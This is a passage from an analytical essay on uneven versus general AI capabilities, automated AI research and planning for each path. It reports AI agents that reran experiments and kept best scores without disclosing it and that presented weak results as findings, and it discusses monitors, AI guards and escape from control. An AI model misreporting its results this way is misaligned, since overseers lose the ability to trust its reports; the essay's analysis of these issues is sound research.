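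They expect cost to drive this, because a firm will not pay for the best general model if a cheaper specialist is good enough, so many specialists will find buyers. Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents discover and use one another's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

*Raven* (2026) gives an exact condition for a team whose members complement one another. If V is the set of subtasks and R_v is the set of agents that can do subtask *v* reliably enough, the condition is

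R_v ≠ ∅ for every *v* in V, and ⋂ R_v = ∅ over all *v* in V.

In words, every subtask has at least one capable agent, and no agent can do them all. Five savants satisfy this condition if each scores 500 in a different domain and 60 in the other four. If every task goes to the right savant, the team scores 500 in all five domains, although each member is below the human level in four.

The condition takes the list of subtasks as given, but drawing up a good list and choosing who does each subtask are also skills. If the planner sent 30 per cent of tasks to the wrong savant, the team's average would fall to 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 60 = 368. That is still far above the human score of 100, but the misassigned work would be worse than an ordinary person's. Work whose parts depend closely on one another is harder to divide, because a specialist in one part may not know which of its details matter to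 the rest.

Genewein and colleagues also describe a collective path to superintelligence, but theirs starts from agents that are already AGIs. Groups of these agents might form automated companies in which the chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, without layers of managers. Such groups might well be superintelligent, but they would not show that savants can be combined, because every member would already be competent at most tasks.

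### When every member has the same weakness

If no agent can do subtask *v*, then R_v is empty, and no way of organising the team will help. Five copies of System A score 500 in one domain and 60 in the other four, just as one copy does. A team can get round some shared limits. For example, models that can each take in only so much text at once can split a long document between them, but only because each of them can read.

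Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible weakness of this kind, the "abstraction barrier". According to this hypothesis, systems that learn mainly from human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could derive general relativity. They add that a collective of such models might still become superintelligent. It might do so by working faster and drawing on more knowledge than any group of people, but if the hypothesis is true, adding more models would not make the collective better at forming new concepts.

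A shared weakness also makes it harder to check results. Drexler recommends comparing rival proposals, sending them to independent reviewers and having another team try to break them, as careful engineers already do. He considers diversity among the systems essential. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, only 0.1 per cent will get past all three when their misses are independent, but 10 per cent will when they all miss the same errors.

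| How the reviewers' misses are related | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses are invisible to all of them | 5% |
| Identical | 10% |

In the middle case, two reviewers together miss about 5.3 per cent of errors and three miss 5.0 per cent, so adding the third barely helps. Tomašev and colleagues expect a team of copies of one model to be easier to coordinate because their aims conflict less, but copies are also the reviewers most likely to miss the same errors.

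### Teams against single models

A team often beats a single model simply because it makes more attempts. Suppose a team consists of five identical copies of a model, with no specialisation, and a perfect checker that picks out any correct answer. If each copy has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving any given task, the team will solve about 92 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). If every copy solves the same 40 per cent of tasks and never the others, the team will solve only 40 per cent. A fair comparison therefore has to give the single model as much computing power as the team.

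Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of identical language models can achieve more together than separately. Specialisation in current teams is often superficial, because the members are one general model with different instructions. The gain then tends to come from working in parallel, which saves time but adds no new skills.

Companies already sell AI teams as products. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 as a single model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of real command-line work, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. It also has an "ultra mode" that delegates work to other agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the Ultra version a research project at which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had already failed. The Ultra version failed in nearly all the same ways. Delegating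 the work did not make the project succeed, but the two agents used different models and software, so the result does not measure the effect of teamwork.

A second agent and outside AI review tools also reviewed the original agents' work. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings and continued with the same approach. In this case the reviewers had no shared blind spot, but no member of the team could act on their criticism.

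Better evidence that savant systems can be combined into a general one would be a team of systems, each clearly worse than people in some domains, that beat the best single model across a wide range of work at equal cost. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, in enough domains to count as general. If one broad model always did as well at the same cost, combining savants might still be possible, but there would be little reason to do it.

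### Networks that include people

Schneider argues that people themselves are becoming parts of a larger intelligence. Schneider sets out the argument in four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent", meaning either a savant or a superintelligence.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a "global brain", an integrated and adaptive system that spans the internet and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
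3. People become nodes of the global brain by exchanging information with it in both directions, through phones, wearable computers or brain implants.
4. If the first three premises hold, these people are part of the global brain.

The conclusion is that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She is unsure whether the second is true yet, because such a system could have hidden capacities, but thinks it is likely to be true within five to ten years. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't require the global brain to be superintelligent. A savant is enough to satisfy the first premise, so the global brain could be a savant too.

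Counting people as part of the system also makes generality too easy to achieve. Sotos depicts a person and a savant as one system that matches a human everywhere and far exceeds one in two domains. A person with a pocket calculator fits that description about as well. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably trivialises their idea. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. The obvious test of what machines can do is to remove the people and see which tasks the network can still complete.

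### A savant that builds the rest

AlphaZero's developers could not have beaten it at chess, so a builder does not need to be good at a task to build a system that is. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at vision, medicine and law might therefore produce models that were good at all three.

Drexler similarly argues that AI will speed up its own development, because it will let people automate more and more human tasks, and whatever remains of AI research is a set of human tasks. He expects this recursive improvement to happen across a system of tools and researchers, without requiring a program that rewrites itself. He assumes that AI can eventually speed up every human task, which is close to what sceptics deny, but for a research savant this has to be true only of the tasks in AI research.

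Genewein and colleagues compare improvement through better code and designs to genetic evolution, and improvement through the build-up of data, tools and proofs to cultural evolution. A group of agents can also improve by dividing its labour more efficiently and reinvesting what it saves. AlphaZero improved through data alone, learning from games against itself while its design stayed fixed.

A system learning chess also finds out who won each game. A research system that knew no medicine would need some other way to find out whether its latest medical model was better than the one before. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. A savant may therefore be able to build only skills that a person or an automatic test can score.

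AI research also involves more varied work than the word "savant" suggests. Epoch AI has divided a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. A system could easily score 5 on some and 0 on others. The best evidence that a savant-like system could build a general one would be a system that lacked some skill, such as reading pictures, and developed, without human help, a model that had it.

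### The tenth that stays slow

If a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. With 90 per cent of the work running 100 times faster, this is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall gain if that share runs 100 times faster | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
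| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Large experiments and chip manufacturing are probably among the slow parts of AI research, and faster thinking can speed them up only so far. The share of research time they take up is not fixed, however, because researchers who think a hundred times faster can plan their experiments more carefully or look for methods that need fewer of them.

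Even a ninefold gain would fit ten years of research into 13 months. The tenth of the work that stays slow therefore limits the pace but does not close the route. That would require a necessary step that neither the machine nor the people working with it could carry out at all.

### Research with a score and research without one

AI has made rapid progress on research tasks that have a clear measure of success. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague instruction.

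In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, from a language model. Public benchmarks already measured each kind. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

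Chen and colleagues built those agents with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In the Kirgis study, no benchmark defined success. Each agent received the central question of a paper that was not yet public, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

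The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. Anonymous review would have had its own problems, since an experiment at the same conference suggested that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

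*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

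Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will on average make a useless method look 1.5 points better than it is. The models barely mentioned this in their write-ups, or didn't mention it at all, so a person would have to check everything such a model produced.

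Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the human method from their training data, but neither matched it. This suggests that AI may still lack some engineering skill as well as ideas, since getting a delicate method to work is harder than getting an experiment to run. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

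The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had expected roughly this pattern, judging engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The pattern also matches the effect of verifiable rewards elsewhere, where systems are strongest at work a program can mark. So the best candidates for a research savant have uneven abilities even within AI research.

### Forecasts for 2027

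The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects the remaining gaps to close very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They now give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

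Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. The estimate has the advantage of being about real work, but the formula above shows that we can infer little from it about the work that remains. A company could become 1.5 times as fast by making a third of its research almost instantaneous, while the other two thirds stayed as hard to automate as before.

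The failed tests don't refute the forecast either. More capable models have since replaced the ones tested, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. The 2027 forecast would look realistic if experts began to accept the results regularly, while continued rejections through 2027 would count heavily against it.

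FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon has not crossed it. This forecast is more cautious, but it covers only whether one company makes one announcement, so the two forecasts can both be right.

### Whether the returns run out

The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2024 that research tends to yield less for the same effort once people have made the easy discoveries. AI that helps improve AI might then improve it more and more slowly. Computer chips are the standard example. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at the usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

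Progress speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the work each new improvement requires. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one also requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, they take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 48 months, however many improvements there are. The more dramatic forecasts describe this mathematical singularity, but in reality some physical or economic limit would intervene long before it. If each improvement instead requires three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though research keeps getting faster.

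Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If the effective computing power available for AI grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them at the same cost after little more than a year. Part of that growth comes from spending, which rises about 2.5-fold a year and cannot keep rising forever. Better hardware and algorithms alone give about 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold growth a year, at which rate an 18-fold increase takes about two years. That is still far shorter than the decades over which the chip industry's needs grew. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their reply covers only the researchers' thinking, and that artificial researchers also have to run experiments.

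Diminishing returns are a strong objection to an intelligence explosion within months, but a weaker one to the research route itself. In the slow example above, the improvements still arrive. The route would fail only if the next improvement became too expensive while the systems still had serious gaps. Nobody can yet tell whether that will happen, because AI has only begun to do AI research. Genewein and colleagues propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early measurements to estimate when the gains would level off and at what level of ability.

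## What each view implies for planning

Developers and governments have to plan before anyone knows which abilities machines will acquire last, or whether AI research will hit diminishing returns. A plan that suits one order of events can fail under another. For instance, a company that waits for human-level AI before it tightens its security will act too late if dangerous AI arrives earlier.

### If even generality comes first

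If AI reaches the human level in nearly everything at about the same time, AGI can serve as a warning sign. On the Standard View, human-level AI soon improves itself into a superintelligence, and people may have only one chance to control it. Planners who accept this view would have safety research, security and legal powers ready before AGI, and would stop and check when it arrives. Schneider agrees that there may be only one chance, but she denies that strict AGI has to come first.

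They would mainly watch a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If they set their alarm threshold 28 points above the current best score, they would have two years to prepare at the long-run trend of 14 points a year, but 11 months at the pace of mid to late 2026, when the top score rose 13 points in about five months. Preparations that take two years therefore have to start well before the date implied by the long-run trend.

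Governments would also have to prepare for sudden unemployment. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI with similar ability across tasks might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and might then replace them quickly in many occupations. AI with uneven abilities would be more likely to work alongside people, who would still do parts of the job better. This is a hypothesis, and firms might instead reorganise jobs around whatever the AI does well.

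The drawback of using AGI as an alarm is that it depends on the last abilities to reach human level. In the earlier example of a system that gains 20 points a year, vision took two years to reach the human level of 100, and writing rose from 140 to 180 in that time. If writing became dangerous at 150, an alarm that waited for vision would go off 18 months late.

### If savants come first

Schneider warns that people who regard strict AGI as a necessary stage could overlook existing chatbots. If she is right, a warning threshold set at strict AGI might never be reached. Planners who take this seriously need a separate threshold and response for each strong ability that could do serious harm, such as hacking or persuasion.

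The leading companies' safety frameworks already look for dangerously strong individual skills, mainly in hacking and in help with weapons. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's general level as well, because a complicated attack draws on several skills. Suppose an attack requires reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge, and a model has a 70 per cent chance of managing each. It would complete the whole attack 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). If each chance rose to 90 per cent, it would succeed 73 per cent of the time, but a threshold of 95 per cent on any single skill would miss this change.

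Skill at AI research probably deserves the strictest threshold, because a system that had it might be able to develop the other skills it lacked. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers as early as 2027.

Using many thresholds also makes false alarms more frequent. With 20 thresholds, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. No company would halt its work that often. A sensible first response is a minor step, such as repeating the test and limiting access in the meantime. More disruptive steps can follow if the result holds up.

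Savants also bring a risk of accidents. Morris and colleagues use the name "Golem Problem" for a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. A developer who tests only for dangerous strengths would miss this risk, so developers also have to test for weaknesses, especially a poor grasp of context.

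Testing one system at a time has a further limit, which Schneider calls the megasystem control problem. Different companies build services that interact on the internet, their safeguards may not work together, and no company or government has authority over the whole. She compares studying a single chatbot to explaining a flock by looking at one bird. It may also be hard to tell where one network ends and another begins. Ten services form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups, so regulators could not test every combination in advance. They would have to monitor services in use and be able to disconnect one quickly.

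### If some gaps are permanent

Human oversight remains useful wherever machines stay weak. Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven system may depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities. Planners would then identify the weak areas, train people in them, and require human approval for decisions that depend on those areas.

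How much this helps depends on where the gaps are. Being unable to fold laundry would not make a system less dangerous as a hacker. A permanent weakness in moral reasoning, which Schneider raises as a possibility, would make a powerful system more dangerous, and people would have to catch its mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer can check 50. Random checks would catch one bad decision every two days. If all the bad decisions fell among 50 that the developer could recognise as moral questions, the reviewer could check all 50. Knowing where the gaps are therefore matters more than the number of reviewers.

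It is risky to assume that a weakness is permanent just because it has lasted so far. Models went from unreliable multiplication to research-level mathematics in about three years. Someone might also combine a system with one that lacks its weakness. A rule that relies on a weakness should require a new test for every major model, and should lapse if the weakness disappears.

Those who think general machine intelligence cannot be built, as Landgrebe and Smith do, would see little point in preparing for superintelligence. They would still have reason to prepare for savant-like systems, because a narrow system can be dangerous when a person supplies the abilities it lacks.

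### Sotos's case for putting savants first

Sotos thinks this combination of a person and a savant deserves more attention than superintelligence. He distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. An intelligence without peripheral systems cannot hurt anyone. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so in Switzerland. A malicious person with savant software can already use most of the peripheral systems that a superintelligence would have on its first day.

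Biotechnology worries him most. It needs little heavy industry, software is reducing the expertise it requires, and society supports it because it saves lives. Many people may therefore become able to cause a catastrophe with it, whereas he counts only two who could start a global nuclear war.

His formula shows why the number of people matters. Let *N* be the number of independent actors who are able to end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Civilisation then survives for *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time:

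*T* = ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.693 / (*N* × *P*).

With 3,000 actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median *T* is 0.693 / 0.003 = 231 years. A superintelligence exactly as dangerous as each of them would be actor number 3,001 and would shorten *T* by 28 days. With 30,000 actors, *T* is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. Savant software that raised the number of actors from 3,000 to 30,000 would shorten *T* by 208 years. On these assumptions, the spread of dangerous abilities among people matters far more than the arrival of one equally dangerous superintelligence.

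The result depends mostly on the assumption that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a hostile superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to 50,000 of his human actors. Adding it to the original 3,000 reduces the median to 0.693 / 0.053, or about 13 years, which is a reduction of 218 years instead of 28 days. He replies that 50,000 dangerous people are a nearer and more probable prospect than software with the goal of killing everyone, but this is a judgement about the future and does not follow from the formula.

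He chose 5 per cent a year to be generous. The figure comes from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave 5 per cent odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Spread over those 92 years, the odds come to about 0.056 per cent a year. The table gives the median survival time in years for both annual rates and three numbers of human actors.

| Annual risk from a superintelligence | 300 human actors | 3,000 human actors | 30,000 human actors |
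|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,310 | 231 | 23 |
| 0.056% | 808 | 195 | 23 |
| 5% | 14 | 13 | 9 |

Sotos is right that a superintelligence makes almost no difference if it poses a 0.056 per cent risk and there are 30,000 human actors. If its risk is 5 per cent, reducing the number of dangerous people from 3,000 to 300 gains less than a year. The larger of the two risks dominates the result, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

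One of his own figures suggests that the human risk may be lower than he fears. As a rough count of people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques, he uses the 180,000 who published at least five papers in the field between 2008 and 2015. At one in a million each, the median would be less than four years, and civilisation would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting the 11 years since 2015. It did last. Either far fewer people have the ability, or each is less likely to use it. (The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be around to consult the record if civilisation had ended.)

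The formula also treats a superintelligence as one actor, although its owner could run thousands of copies, and it assumes the risks never change.

Sotos's practical advice is stronger than the ranking. He wants governments to make peripheral systems harder to misuse, as the United States has tried to do to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Such protection works against both people and machines. If it halved every actor's chance of success, including the superintelligence's, every number in the table would double. A superintelligence might invent a new kind of weapon, but it would still need materials and equipment that take time to obtain. He argues that protecting against disease is harder because defenders have to prepare for every method an attacker might choose.

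### Microsoft's specialists

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes a plan to build something close to savants. He wants systems that work on particular problems within firm limits on their autonomy, instead of one machine that beats people at everything. He says that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter. He thinks a series of domain-specific superintelligences would be easier to align (give goals compatible with human interests) and to contain.

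Fortune (2025) called the "humanist" label a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. In a news report available on LexisNexis, Suleyman went further and said that specialist models, such as AI that improves battery storage or develops new molecules, could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever". This is plausible if the worry is a machine escaping control, since an AI that designs batteries has neither the skills nor the goals to do so. The claim is much less plausible for misuse, because the most dangerous program Sotos describes is also a specialist that works with molecules.

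Microsoft is also still pursuing generality. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that the company also plans to build frontier models and wants to catch up in the race to AGI. Two of the three applications that Suleyman describes are medicine and clean energy. The third, a companion that helps anyone learn, get things done and feel supported, needs very broad abilities.

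The plan has gone furthest in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that doctors without references were right 22 per cent of the time. On emergency cases the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47.

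These differences are large, but hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot show what would happen to real patients. Microsoft and a Boston hospital plan to compare the system's advice with that of doctors while patients receive their normal care.

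The most useful result for planning is how much of the performance came from the general-purpose models inside the system. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies. The table shows their scores on the hard cases, as reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026).

| Model | On its own | With MAI-DxO |
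|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |

The panel of agents helped in every row, and helped the weakest model most. But GPT-5 with only a short prompt beat Gemini with the whole panel, and on emergency cases the panel made little or no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, the physician Yesil (2026) likewise concludes that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting".

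MAI-DxO is therefore a specialised product with a general system inside. It is narrow because Microsoft decides what it may be used for, but the model inside can also write code or plan a business. These limits are useful because an assistant that can only order tests and suggest diagnoses has few ways to do harm. But they do not make the underlying model easier to align, and its developer still has to secure it. A model trained only on medicine would come closer to what Suleyman describes. Microsoft is training a base model for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, due in 2027, though its training may also cover other subjects.

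### AI without goals of its own

Other proposals would limit what AI does on its own initiative. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He would encourage tools like protein-folding programs, which are intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. He would forbid systems that combine all three at a high level until people know how to control them, and would enforce the ban through limits on computing power and strict legal liability.

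The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would be broad but would not pursue goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. It could also safeguard against harm from other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

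The guard's risk limit would have to account for how often the other system acts. Suppose the guard blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the other system takes 10,000 actions a day that each carry a 1 in 20,000 chance. Every action passes, and serious harm occurs about once every two days.

Both proposals address machines that act against human wishes, and they would help whether the machines' abilities were even or lopsided. They do less to prevent people from misusing machines. A tool that answers questions accurately and has no goals of its own can still help someone with bad goals, although a guard could screen the questions too.

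The main objection is that competition rewards generality and autonomy. Most customers would rather have a system that books the trip than one that lists the flights. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Suleyman concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and writes that overcoming this will take coordination among companies and governments.

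Goldfeder and colleagues instead expect competition to favour specialists that outperform general systems in their own fields. For medicine and science, they recommend building the strongest specialists available and engineering the coordination between them where a task needs several. If they are right, the safer systems will also be the more profitable ones, and Microsoft's plan needs little outside help. AlphaFold supports their view, but the diagnostic results count somewhat against it, because a general model without medical specialisation came within about four points of the full system. Because the evidence is mixed, a government that wants AI to stay narrow or passive should not expect the market to keep it that way.

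### Restricting a model over one ability

Anthropic planned around a single ability in April 2026, when it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Mythos Preview was a broad model, but the decision did not depend on whether it counted as an AGI.

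A threshold for "hacking" covers at least two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A developer that tested only the ability to find flaws might have seen no reason to hold the model back.

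In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The earlier restriction gave defenders about two months before a comparable model became generally available. If an organisation fixes 5 per cent of its remaining flaws each week, it will have fixed 37 per cent after nine weeks. A short delay therefore mainly helps organisations that can make repairs quickly.

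The safeguards in Claude Fable 5 also make the product deliberately more uneven, because users who ask for certain kinds of help get a less capable system. This is a practical alternative to withholding a whole model, provided the company can recognise dangerous requests. Anthropic adopted both measures voluntarily, and neither would bind a rival that developed the same ability.

### What triggers current laws

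The main laws on advanced AI apply whether or not AGI or superintelligence exists. They mostly cover broad models that took a great deal of computing power to train, and they often impose their heaviest duties only on rich companies.

| Law | What brings a model or developer under it |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A broad model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |
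| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large developer of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | A large developer of frontier models |
| The European Union's AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Significant generality; stricter duties normally begin above 10²⁵ operations |

Specific abilities matter in these laws, but usually only after a law already applies. Once SB 53 applies, a large developer must publish how it assesses certain catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. The European Commission can also place a model under the stricter duties because of its abilities, even if it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

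A dangerous savant could therefore fall outside all four sets of rules. Suppose a small company that earns far less than $500 million trains a program on biological data alone, using 10²⁴ operations. The program is not general, and it uses a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of Europe's. It might still have the ability that worries Sotos. Other laws may apply, including criminal law and the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, but they depend on what someone does with the program.

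Legislators could write a trigger for a particular field. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold is still only a proxy for ability, but it would have covered the program in the example.

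Limits on computing power also weaken with time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate behind Genewein and colleagues' estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²⁵ in two years. The new model would be just as dangerous but would not trigger the California law. Testing what models can do avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which models to test. Computing power can help with that decision because it is easy to measure before training begins.

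### Plans against trajectories

A planner who is unsure which abilities will come first should prefer measures that help in several cases, and should also consider what would be lost by adopting a measure that proved unnecessary. Better detection of disease outbreaks and more secure computer networks would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, because epidemics and hackers already exist. A policy of building only specialists, however, might mean giving up a general system that would have been both safe and useful.

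Timing matters too. Most of the measures below can run side by side, but waiting for AGI rules out early action.

| Measure | Even generality comes first | Savants come first, then superintelligence | Machines stay savants | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AGI before acting | Gives a usable warning if preparations are ready | Too late for the first dangerous abilities | The warning may never come | A bet on even progress |
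| Set a threshold for each dangerous ability | Useful, though many may be crossed at about the same time | Essential | Essential | Holds up in all three |
| Track the general level of ability | Essential | Useful, because attacks combine skills | Useful for as long as the level rises | Holds up in all three |
| Protect laboratories, networks and weapons from misuse | Useful against people and machines | Useful against people and machines | Useful against people with savants | Holds up in all three |
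| Require human approval where machines are weak | Soon loses its value | Buys time until the gaps close | Keeps its value | Strongest if the gaps last |
| Build only specialists | General rivals may overtake them | Reduces the risk of losing control, but not misuse | Gives up little | A bet on lasting gaps, unless rivals agree to do the same |
| Build AI that does not pursue goals | Helps if rivals do the same | Helps if rivals do the same, but leaves misuse | Leaves misuse, the main danger | Depends on agreement more than on the trajectory |
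| Regulate by generality, computing power and revenue | Covers the leading developers | Misses small developers of specialists | Misses small developers of specialists | Needs triggers for specific abilities as well |
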